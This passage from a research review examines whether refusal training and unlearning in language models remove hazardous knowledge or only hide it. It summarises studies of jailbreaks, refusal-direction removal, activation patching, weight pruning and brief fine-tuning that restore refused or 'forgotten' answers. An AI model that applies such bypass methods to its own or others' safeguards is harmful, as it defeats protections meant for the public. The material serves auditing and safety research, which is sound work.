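The angle between the two directions varies by layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The directions were most similar around layer 12 and moved apart in the late layers, roughly 20 to 28. An auditor who measured only at layer 12 could easily mistake one signal for the other.

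Chua and colleagues then examined successful jailbreaks at layer 27. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal active, while prompts that reworded the request did the reverse. Prompts that disguised the request as computer code suppressed both signals. The results for reworded prompts are hard to reconcile with any simple account in which the refusal signal determines whether the model refuses, because the model answered even though that signal was active.

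Averaged over the first 32 tokens of the reply, both signals were strong again for the persona and reworded prompts, while the model was writing the harmful answer. For the code prompts they were weaker, but still distinguishable from those in harmless replies. The model could apparently recognise harmful content in its own text that it had missed in the request, but by then it had started to comply. Hazard features can therefore be active in a reply when the model complies as well as when it refuses.

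HARC is also a training method that tries to make the two signals occur together. Let *c*₁ be the cosine between the hidden state and the harm direction at the end of the instruction, and *c*₂ the cosine with the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. For a harmful prompt, training reduces the quantity

*L* = max(0, *m* − *c*₁) + max(0, *m* − *c*₂)

where *m* is a target that both cosines should reach. If *m* were 0.5 and a jailbreak produced a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1, the first term would be 0 and the second 0.4, so training would strengthen only the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, training pushes both cosines down to zero or below. Similar terms apply to the reply, and two further terms teach the model to refuse harmful requests in words and keep its behaviour on harmless ones close to the original.

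This table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data. Attack success is averaged over four kinds of jailbreak, and the next column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused | Average capability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 |
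| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 0.717 |

Ordinary training made the models safer partly by making them refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. HARC made them refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, which suggests that the original models did not fully use the information in the harm signal when refusing. But the two terms in *L* are separate, so training raises each signal on harmful prompts without requiring one to cause the other. The results show that strengthening both signals works well, but they are weaker evidence that the model now refuses because it recognises harm.

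HARC had little to strengthen when the original model barely represented harm. Attacks that used code still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama, down from 35%. Further training on about 160 harmful examples was also enough to break the protection. Chua and colleagues suggest that HARC is easier to reverse than broader methods because it changes so little of the hidden state.

### Recognising harm without refusing

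It is hard to tell whether an ordinary model recognises harm before it settles on a refusal, because both happen within a single pass through the layers. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that pass the hidden state through the same block of layers several times. Each pass is a loop, and whoever runs the model can stop it early to save computing power. The Ouro models, for example, normally use four loops.

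These are the results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a version with extra training in reasoning. The harm probe's score is an AUROC.

| Loops | Harm probe | Maths problems solved | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests helped with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.97 | 30.8% | 30.6% | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 69.2% | 70.5% | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 77.5% | 87.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% |

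After one loop, a probe could separate harmful from harmless requests almost as well as after four, but the model had lost most of its selective refusal. The selectivity bound also greatly understates what the model represents after one loop. The refusal rates differ by only 13 points, so selectivity requires a distance of just 0.13, whereas a probe score of 0.97 requires a distance of at least 0.74.

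The one-loop figures are less reliable than the others because many replies were too garbled to count, and Azizi and colleagues kept only 98 of the 260 replies to harmful prompts. With two loops, over 99% of replies were coherent, and the pattern was the same but weaker. The model kept 89% of its accuracy in maths but helped with harmful requests about five times as often.

To find out what the early loops lacked, the researchers calculated a refusal direction after each loop. In Ouro-1.4B, the direction after one loop had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the final one. Removing the final direction at full depth cut this model's refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 13% and of harmless prompts from 15% to 5%. The same intervention had much less effect on the other two models tested, reducing refusals from 98% to 75% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and from 95% to 89% in the larger Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.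 Those models must therefore also be able to refuse by other means.

Adding the direction back after one loop raised Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's refusal rate from 32% to 91% on harmful prompts and from 49% to 69% on harmless ones. This restored some selectivity, presumably because the direction acted on harm information that was already present. In the other two models, it raised both rates by similar amounts, so refusals returned but were no more selective.

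The gap between recognising harm and refusing probably comes from how developers train these models. Standard refusal training corrects only the output of the last loop. When Azizi and colleagues gave Ouro-1.4B more of this training and then ran it for only one loop, it refused 98% of harmful prompts but also 87% of harmless ones. With training at randomly chosen depths, it still refused 98% of harmful prompts, but the share of harmless prompts it refused fell to 59%.

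Ordinary models may not share this weakness. Removing two of the 28 layers from Qwen3-1.7B left it with 63% of its ability in maths and 89% of the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. The looped models show that a model can represent harm without refusing, but they don't show that models usually lose refusal first.

### What the refusal signal depends on

The harm direction summarises a difference between groups of requests, so it can't show what a model uses to refuse a particular request. Reblitz-Richardson investigated this in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, by swapping parts of the hidden state between matched requests that called for opposite judgements. If swapping one part changes the refusal signal, the refusal must depend on that part.

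The test compared refusal with moral judgement, the model's assessment of whether something is right or wrong. Reblitz-Richardson found a set of directions related to moral content and exchanged more and more of them. Each percentage is the share of the full effect that the exchange reproduced.

| Moral directions exchanged | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
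| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Including more than three moral directions changed OLMo's moral judgement further but had no further effect on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, more than all 16 moral directions did. OLMo's refusals therefore appear to depend on a fairly narrow signal of harm and on other information outside the moral directions, rather than on the broader content it uses to judge right and wrong.

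This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The test used 42 pairs of requests, and the uncertainty range for the main difference it measured, between refusal and moral judgement, includes zero. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests, so there were few refusals to explain. In Llama-3.1-8B, exchanging moral content affected refusal (85%) about as much as moral judgement (79%), and removing the refusal direction lowered the model's accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%. The harm judgement behind a refusal may therefore be narrower in some models than in others.

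### From the topic of a request to a refusal

For the pathogen case, the auditor also needs to know whether features for the topic contribute to the refusal. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps behind refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asked how to make a bomb, features for bombs and weapons activated features for harmful requests and refusals, which made "I", the first word of the refusal, more likely. In another example from the paper, a model that had not recognised a disguised request began to answer it.

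*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a way to search for the topic features that matter for a given request. It uses Gemma-2-2b-it, the chat version of the small model that DeLeeuw audited most closely. The refusal signal, *R*, is how far the hidden state at the end of the prompt points along the refusal direction at layer 15. The search measures how much *R* would change if the hidden state at layer 5 changed slightly, and then checks which SAE features point the same way:

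score of a feature = Σ (gradient of *R* at token *t*) · *d*

Here *d* is the feature's direction. The dot multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the sum runs over the tokens of the prompt. A feature with a high score should strengthen the refusal signal if it becomes more active.

The researchers tried this on three harmless prompts that the model normally answered. One asked how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium. A feature for infectious disease scored among the highest, and adding it to the prompt's hidden states made the model refuse, citing "a potentially dangerous pathogen". Adding a feature for death also made it refuse, with a warning about serious infections and death. For a prompt about getting a client to pay for a service, adding a feature for scams made the model refuse to help with scamming people.

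Adding different features to the same prompt produced different refusals, each matching the feature added. This suggests that the features changed what the model took the request to be about. It is better evidence than the reasons stated in the refusals, because in the yoga example from Arditi and colleagues, adding the refusal direction also produced a refusal with a stated reason.

However, these experiments show only that topic features can cause a refusal. The researchers wrote all three prompts close to the border between answering and refusing, and added each feature at about the highest level it normally reaches. They did not remove the infectious-disease feature from a dangerous request to see whether the model would then answer. They suspected that their method would work poorly on requests the model already refuses, because the refusal signal may be so strong that small changes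 make little difference.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT into two parts, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model. Removing the harm part lowered refusals of harmful requests and left other refusals nearly unchanged. Of the 15 highest-ranked features for the harm part, only three were directly about harm, such as warnings about medication. Four concerned subject areas, including biology procedures and computer security, and most of the rest concerned the form of the conversation or had no obvious relevance.

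In Gemma, features for a subject such as biology seem to be mixed into the signal that produces refusals of harmful requests. This may help explain why DeLeeuw's supposed refusal features were active in nearly every answer about biology. It also makes the inactivity of topic features a poor test of whether a refusal is sound, because in some models those features may help cause the refusal.

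## Testing whether the refused answer is present inside the model

A model can recognise that a request is about a poison without having learned how to make it. The experiments on harm and refusal directions test recognition, so they don't show whether a refusing model also contains the answer. That is harder to test, because researchers need to know what the model would have answered. Some have used questions whose answer is a single number or one of two options. Others have disabled parts of a model to see whether it can still write harmful answers.

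### Reading refused numbers from hidden states

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) asked three small chat models for numbers about 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. Examples include the average IQ in a country and the share of people in an occupation who have a criminal record. On average, the models refused 63% of the time. Shrivastava and Holtzman then used jailbreaks to get a number for each question and tried to predict those numbers from hidden states.

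None of the questions asked for a dangerous method, and some refusals had little to do with harm. Gemma 2 2B refused every question about the average income of an occupation, while the larger Gemma 2 9B refused none.

The probes did not use hidden states from the refused questions. The researchers gave each model the sentence "This document describes", followed by the name of a country, occupation or person, and recorded the hidden state *h* at the last token. For each question and layer, they fitted a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*:

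predicted answer = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

They chose the weights *w* to fit the answers for some of the names and tested the probe on others. For occupations, the correlation between predicted and actual answers in Gemma 2 9B was around 0.7 on most questions and above 0.9 on some. A correlation of 0.7 means the prediction accounts for about half of the variation in the answers (0.7² = 0.49). The two smaller models did worse, though many of their correlations were around 0.6. For the average IQ of countries, correlations exceeded 0.8 across the models. These figures slightly overstate the probe's accuracy because they come from whichever layer did best.

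The models may have made up their numbers in response to the jailbreak. If so, hidden states recorded during the jailbreak should predict the numbers much better than hidden states from the neutral sentence. With one of the two jailbreaks, the correlation rose by more than 0.1 for nearly every question. With the other, the change ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a gain of 0.9. Shrivastava and Holtzman consider the improvement surprisingly small, but it does not rule out that the numbers were partly made up.

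The researchers also trained probes on the base models, which had no refusal training and answered without a jailbreak, and applied those probes to the chat models. On many questions about countries and occupations, they worked about as well as probes trained on the chat models themselves, so refusal training seems to have left this information in much the same form. The base-model probes often failed on questions about political leaders and invented people, but the chat-model probes had also done poorly on those questions, and there were no facts about the invented people for the models to learn.

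Shrivastava and Holtzman argue that the models still use this information and that it may influence answers to other questions. For example, a model that associates an occupation with low intelligence might recommend less demanding courses to someone who mentions having that job. To support this, they asked the models to compare up to 15,000 pairs of names for each question, such as which of two occupations has the higher average IQ, and turned the answers into a ranking. For IQ and the share of women in an occupation, the ranking from Gemma 2 9B had a correlation above 0.7 with the probe's predictions. However, they needed a jailbreak to get these comparisons too, and they did not test whether changing the hidden states changes the ranking. The result shows that two ways of extracting the same information agree, which is weak evidence that the information influences advice such as course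 recommendations.

### Availability to an outside reader

Shrivastava and Holtzman recorded the hidden states without asking the model for a number. After training on many examples with answers, the probe could estimate from those states what the model would say. It can't have found an answer that the model had composed and then withheld, because nothing had prompted the model to compose one.

A probe may succeed by reading information other than the refused answer. For example, a probe that predicts a model's answers about countries' average IQ could do well by reading how wealthy each country is, if those answers tend to follow wealth. The probe would then be producing the refused estimate by combining facts the model would discuss openly.

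Researchers can check for such shortcuts by giving words random labels and seeing whether a probe learns those equally well, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. If it does, its success on the real labels may come from memorising words. Researchers can also test how well the wording of a question predicts the answer without any hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies this second check to every probe and notes that such controls remain rare. Shrivastava and Holtzman describe neither check.

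Even a sound probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* reports that probes could recover the number of objects from certain final-layer states in image models, but swapping those states no longer affected the model's count. Tiwari and colleagues compared the 100 features most closely aligned with their truth probe to the 100 features to which the model's answer was most sensitive, and found that only 12 were in both groups.

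An estimate that captures half of the variation in salaries is informative, but a recipe with half of its steps right may not work at all. Shrivastava and Holtzman acknowledge that they tested only numerical answers, not other kinds such as help with a harmful task.

Better evidence of suppressed knowledge comes from models that sometimes state it themselves. For example, the censored Qwen3 models studied in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) often gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally gave correct ones.

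### How a harmful purpose changes an answer

In Anthropic's experiment with two-choice questions, a statement of harmful intent lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 100% to 48.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that deliberately chose the wrong option every time would have scored 0%, and anyone who noticed could have worked out the right answers.

The researchers first checked whether Claude had come to treat the wrong options as correct. It mostly had not, since the feature that marks correct answers was weaker than usual but still favoured the right option in most cases. They then examined the attention heads that normally carry the chosen option forward, in case Claude had selected the right option and switched to the other at the last moment.

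An attention head compares the token where the model is about to answer with each earlier token. The answering token supplies a query, a list of numbers that represents what the model needs at that point. Each earlier token supplies a key, which represents what that token has to offer. The head computes

attention score = query · key

and copies more information from tokens with higher scores. In an ordinary question, a feature for needing an answer forms part of the query and the correct-answer feature forms part of the key. The two match well, so the head copies the letter of the right option.

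After a statement of harmful intent, the query also contains a refusal feature, which is typically active when Claude detects harm and offers the user an alternative. This feature lowers the score of any token whose key contains features for harm. For example, if the right and wrong options would normally score 5 and 3, and their harm penalties are 4 and 1 respectively, the scores become 1 and 2, and the head copies the wrong letter. The right option's penalty is presumably larger because a correct answer to a dangerous question tends to look more harmful.

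Countering the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. Making the wrong option appear more harmful to the model raised it to 81%, which supports the idea that the penalty depends on harm. The refusal feature had almost no direct interaction with the correct-answer feature, so the mechanism seems to suppress whatever appears harmful, whether or not it is true. Weakening the harm feature on the right option did not reliably restore the answer, perhaps because several features represent harm.

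The right answer therefore stayed represented in most cases, but the heads often failed to carry it forward, so Claude did not select it and then conceal it. The experiment also gives causal evidence that a model uses its representation of harm to withhold an answer. An auditor who saw active harm features in this case would be seeing part of the mechanism that withheld the answer.

The base model still scored 100% after the harmful statements, so the behaviour emerged during later training, although the mechanism may have existed before. The researchers found similar interactions when users described symptoms and wanted a diagnosis, or asked for a fake invoice. But these are preliminary notes on one model, and producing a method from memory could depend on different mechanisms than choosing between two options.

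### Releasing an answer and restoring a refusal

In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct either to answer two-choice questions or to withhold the answers for safety reasons. When told to withhold them, the model never gave the answer, but a probe identified the correct option every time.

The researchers then replaced parts of the hidden state in one run with the corresponding parts from the other. A change at a single token made the refusing model give the correct answer every time, although half of these replies still contained refusal wording. A change of the same size in the other direction reduced correct answers but never produced a refusal. Changing the hidden state at three tokens produced refusals in 84% of cases, but extending the change to a fourth token undid the effect, so changing more of the hidden state did not always make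 refusals more likely.

Liu and colleagues also report the difference in a measure of whether the hidden state favours the correct option, but this difference is harder to interpret. The measure was 50% both after the single-token change towards refusal and in the original refusing run, so the change may have completely suppressed the preference for the correct answer.

The asymmetry does not appear with every strong instruction. When the researchers told the model to give the wrong option instead of refusing, a single-token change worked in both directions. In a version with whole sentences, a single-token change also imposed the wrong-answer sentence every time, so length can't fully explain why refusals were hard to restore.

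The single-token release may not show that the refusing model held the answer, because the replacement came from a run in which the model was about to give that answer and may have brought the answer with it. Another test avoids this problem by removing only the average difference between refusing and answering, which does not identify the answer to any particular question. At the most effective settings, correct answers rose from 0% to 100% in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 4 models, and to 50% in Mistral-7B. Those models must have had the answer available or been able to work it out from the question. The test had no effect on Qwen2.5-14B or Qwen2.5-32B.

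In all these tests, the questions were harmless and the model refused because the prompt told it to. Liu and colleagues also tried 108 cases with real harmful requests and kept the 66 in which the model answered and refused reliably enough to compare. The change towards answering produced harmful answers in 59% to 64% of cases, depending on the layer. The change towards refusal worked in 45% of cases at the earliest layer tested and in almost none at later ones. The asymmetry extends beyond two-choice questions, but the cases were mostly requests for speeches and social media threads, which may need little specialist knowledge.

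On another set of harmful requests, which the model refused 99% of the time, a linear probe classified the requests into ten categories of harm with 52% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. But these categories cover only the topic of the hazard, not the content of the answer.

### The weights behind harmful answers

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that models need to write harmful answers, then set those weights to zero, a technique called pruning. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses on every prompt.

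To find these weights, they calculated a loss for each harmful answer, *L* = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives that answer. A higher loss means that the model is less likely to write it. The score of a weight *W* is

score = *W* × (change in *L* per unit change in *W*)

Setting *W* to zero changes the loss by roughly the negative of this score. If *W* is 0.5 and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit that *W* rises, the score is −0.1, so setting *W* to zero raises the loss by about 0.1. Orgad and colleagues pruned weights with strongly negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

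The removed weights made up only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's total, or at most 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Across five additional kinds of attack, scores for harmful output fell by 32% to more than 99%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

Some of the reduction came from the models refusing more. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmless requests for financial advice rose from 2% to 70%. Qwen2.5-14B still answered nearly all of these requests but began 73% of its replies with an apology. But harmful output also fell when the researchers disabled refusal. In one such test, Llama's harmfulness score dropped from 0.67 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and pruned models often wrote incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

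Weights that the researchers identified from one type of harm also mattered for others. Removing the weights identified from malware, for instance, substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Because these weights affect several types of harm, they probably belong to a general process for writing harmful answers rather than store the details of a particular dangerous method.

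Orgad and colleagues also tested whether pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After pruning | Qwen2.5-14B, before | After pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests identified as harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests identified as harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
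| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

Both abilities largely survived, with some damage. Llama still identified every harmful request, but it now also classed about a third of the harmless ones as harmful. The models also often refused to discuss harm at all. When the researchers didn't supply the opening words of its reply, the pruned Qwen model refused 99% of requests to explain why something was harmful, up from 1%. The researchers did supply the opening words in the tests behind all the scores in the table except the trivia results.

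Recognising harm was harder to separate from refusing than from writing harmful text. Pruning the weights behind refusal in Qwen reduced the share of harmful requests it identified from 99% to 63% with one method and to 18% with a more aggressive one. Some of the weights the model uses to refuse may therefore also help it recognise harm.

Orgad and colleagues ran a control experiment that limits what their pruning results can show about knowledge. They used the same method to look for the weights behind correct answers to trivia questions. Removing those weights reduced the model's ability to write harmful answers roughly in step with its factual accuracy, so the method could not isolate factual knowledge. This makes the separation of harmful writing more convincing, because the method doesn't separate every ability it targets. But the dangerous facts in a harmful answer may be stored in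 the same way as other facts, and the models pruned for harmful writing lost only about four percentage points on trivia, so they probably kept most of their knowledge.

After further training on 30 harmful examples, the pruned models regained much of their ability to write harmful answers. Thirty examples could hardly have taught them the details of many different requests, so some of that information must have survived the pruning. But some replies had the format of a harmful answer without any usable content, and a judge model rated their answers as less useful to an attacker than those of unpruned models given the same training.

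Safety training seems to make harmful writing separable from a model's other abilities. Orgad and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B at successive stages of training. From supervised fine-tuning onwards, they also tested it with refusal disabled, allowing pruning to lower trivia accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. In that test, pruning reduced harmful output by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after the next stage, in which the model learned to prefer acceptable replies over unacceptable ones. This is evidence against the idea that refusal training changes only the opening words of a reply, although the researchers caution that they could not fully separate the effect of safety training from that of additional training in general.

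### Weak refusals and separate abilities

The best support for the worry that refusals are weak comes from interventions that made refusing models answer, and from brief retraining that brought harmful answers back. Both showed what a model could still do, which a probe cannot show because it measures only what someone else can read from the model. The decoded numbers suggest that refusal training leaves much information in place, but they are little evidence of whether a model could write out a dangerous method.

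The pruned models are the best evidence that recognising harm and producing it are separate abilities. They could still identify dangerous requests and refused more readily than before, but they had lost much of their ability to fulfil them. Their hazard features would probably still be active during a refusal, so an auditor would be wrong to take that activity as a sign that the answer could easily be extracted.

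Still, a pruned model that recovers after a little training retained some of what it had learned. None of these experiments compared a model that contained a dangerous method with an otherwise similar model that had never learned it, which is the comparison the auditor in the pathogen case needs.

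## Applying the same tests to unlearning

A developer who distrusts refusals can try to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. If the removal worked, an auditor would have less reason to worry about hazard features in the model's replies. But most of the unlearned models researchers have examined still contain much of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. One leading method also depends on the model recognising the hazard topic, just as selective refusal does.

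### How representation misdirection works

Li and colleagues (2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) alongside the WMDP benchmark. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, including 1,273 on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses should get about 25% right.

RMU uses two collections of text. The forget set contains hazardous material, such as papers on enhanced pathogens, and the retain set contains text whose content the model should keep. Before training starts, the developer chooses a layer and picks a random direction *u*, a list of numbers with length 1, which stays the same throughout. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, which Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write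 essentially as

*L* = *F* + α*R*

*F* = average of ‖*h* − *cu*‖² over hazardous text

*R* = average of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖² over other text

Here *h* is the hidden state the model in training computes for a token, *h*₀ is the original model's hidden state for the same token, and the double bars stand for distance. *F* is small when the hidden states for hazardous text are near the point *cu*, where *c* is a number the developer sets in advance. *R* is small when the hidden states for other text stay close to *h*₀, and α sets how much *R* counts.

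Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, so the target is (6, 8). In a paper on enhancing a pathogen, the token "virus" starts at (2, 1). Its squared distance from the target is 4² + 7² = 65, and training moves it towards (6, 8). In a nursing textbook, "virus" may start at almost the same place, but training keeps it there. The later layers learned to process hidden states like (2, 1), not (6, 8), so the model tends to produce gibberish on hazardous text.

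Neither part of the loss refers to any fact about pathogens. The loss does, however, require the model to tell the two kinds of text apart. If "virus" had the same hidden state in both, the best possible result with equal amounts of each text would be a compromise between the two targets, and the loss could not fall below

α/(1 + α) × ‖*cu* − *h*₀‖²

With α = 1 in the example, the compromise is (4, 4.5) and the loss stays at 32.5. A model that can distinguish the paper from the textbook can reduce the loss to zero.

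An RMU model therefore has to represent the hazardous topic to suppress its knowledge of it. A model that had lost the knowledge would not need to detect the topic, because it would get the questions wrong anyway.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found evidence of this detection step. They optimised prompts to keep an RMU model from detecting that a question was hazardous, and its accuracy on the biology questions rose from 29.9% to 53.9%. This is what one would expect if detecting the topic sets off the disruption, though the prompts may have worked in some other way.

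RMU also works better on some models than others. Atil and colleagues combined forgetting and general ability into one score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. RMU raised the score of Mistral-7B from 0.28 to 0.40 but left Llama-3.1-8B at 0.29 and Qwen2.5-7B at 0.30. The best value of α varied a lot between models, so poor tuning may explain part of the failure.

### Early evidence that the knowledge remained

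Łucki and colleagues compared RMU with refusal training. They started from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model that answered 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. One version had gone through RMU. They trained another with negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that makes specified answers less likely, and a third to refuse questions on the hazardous topics. For all three, they counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, even if it would have refused to answer in words.

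| Accuracy on WMDP biology questions | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After training | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Best answer read from a middle or late layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| After removing directions from the hidden states | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| After brief training on harmless biology text | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The three models had almost equally low ordinary scores. Reading answers from the layers made RMU look the most thorough and refusal training the least. The interventions in the last two rows reversed that order. The RMU model did as well as the original once certain directions were removed from its hidden states. This intervention did not change the model's weights, so the knowledge must still have been in them.

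This reversal matters more to an auditor than any single score. The RMU model's hidden states looked clean because the method had scrambled them, not because it had removed the knowledge. An audit that treats clean hidden states as a sign of safety could therefore rate highest the model whose knowledge was easiest to restore.

An earlier test removed one direction across all layers of the RMU model and raised its accuracy to 54.2%, recovering about 70% of what it had lost. The remaining 30% could have reflected knowledge that RMU had erased. Łucki and colleagues recovered that accuracy as well by removing a separate direction at each layer.

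They concluded that RMU and NPO mostly hide knowledge, as refusal training does, and questioned whether unlearning had any practical advantage over it. The evidence is most direct for RMU, because the model regained its accuracy without any change to its weights. The NPO model recovered only partly in the table's tests, where the training on harmless biology text used just 10 examples. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully. Those examples contained no hazardous material, so the NPO model must have kept most of the knowledge too.

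Deeb and Roger, also in 2024, tested whether further training revives old knowledge or teaches it again. They trained unlearned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then tested them on others that can't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026). The extra training did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the models must have kept most of those answers through unlearning.

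### How unlearned models hide an answer

These early tests showed that answers came back, but not what had happened to the underlying knowledge in the meantime. *Erase or Hide?*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, offers one explanation. It reports that widely used unlearning methods create new "spurious unlearning neurons", which suppress the target knowledge without removing it. Later training can then weaken those neurons and let the knowledge resurface.

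In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap published a broader study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They examined public checkpoints (saved copies of models) that other researchers had trained to forget the WMDP cybersecurity material. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

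A model can score poorly on a multiple-choice test even if it still prefers the right answer, and Shone and Dunlap's test avoids this problem. In the usual format, the model sees four lettered options and picks a letter, and some of the checkpoints scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared how probable the model found the text of each answer. 凤凰网 reports that in 14 of 23 checkpoints, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Those checkpoints still preferred the right answer but had lost the ability to pick its letter.

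Ranking is still a fairly easy test, since the model only has to favour a text someone else wrote. Some right answers may also seem more plausible than the alternatives even to a model that was never trained on the subject. The best baseline would be a similar model trained without the material. But the original model could answer these questions, and plausibility alone can't easily explain why 14 checkpoints got most of them right.

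The checkpoints hid the knowledge in two ways. In some, text about cybersecurity triggered a disruption of the model's computation, much as in the RMU example. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. The methods that looked most successful on the lettered test worked this way.

In other checkpoints, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers but be suppressed near the output. These came from four methods, including NPO and gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make chosen text less likely. Neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and hundreds of times as active with the TAR method. These methods seem to drown out the facts with a strong signal more than they carefully remove them.

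Interventions support both descriptions. In several checkpoints, returning a few dozen of the model's about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. With two methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the hidden states in one shared direction. Removing that shift raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

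The K-FADE and CUT results also suggest that 14 of 23 is a low estimate. Those checkpoints ranked the right answer first on fewer than half of the questions, so they would pass the ranking test, yet they recovered most of the answers after a single change. Some of the nine checkpoints that passed may really have lost the knowledge, but passing the test isn't enough to show that they did.

### Recovering invented biographies

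With WMDP, nobody knows exactly what a model learned in training or which texts it learned it from. A study by Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts avoided this problem by using fictional biographies, whose facts could not have appeared elsewhere in the model's training data. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a Microsoft Research blog post by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, explains that a model can appear to have forgotten information on standard tests but still reveal it in response to reworded questions and strategic prompts.

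The researchers tested six unlearning methods. With four of them, the models leaked between 72.8% and 84.3% of the facts, compared with 87.5% for a model without unlearning. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) also gives the upper figure. Even the best of the four therefore protected only about 27% of the facts, and the worst did little better than no unlearning.

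These results came from changing the questions, without access to hidden states or weights, so they are more worrying for a deployed model than most of the WMDP results, which required altering the model. But a made-up birthplace is only a word or two long, so leaking one is weak evidence that a model could still write out a long procedure.

### Whether the knowledge sits behind the refusal mechanism

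If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, it might do so through the model's existing refusal mechanism. The 2026 project write-up *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes a direct test of this idea on six checkpoints of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned on the WMDP biology material with a different method. The test removes the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, and checks whether the forgotten answers return.

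Only one checkpoint, trained with a variant of RMU called ILU-RMU, allowed a clean test. Removing the refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but did not improve its accuracy on the biology questions. Statistical uncertainty allowed for a gain of at most 1.4 percentage points. The other checkpoints either produced text too garbled to assess or had no refusal direction that the test could isolate.

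The same ILU-RMU checkpoint did recover when the experiment targeted the change that unlearning had made, not the refusal direction. The table's last column gives accuracy after training on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology. The original model scored 73.2%.

| Method | After unlearning | After removing the unlearning shift | After mathematics training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
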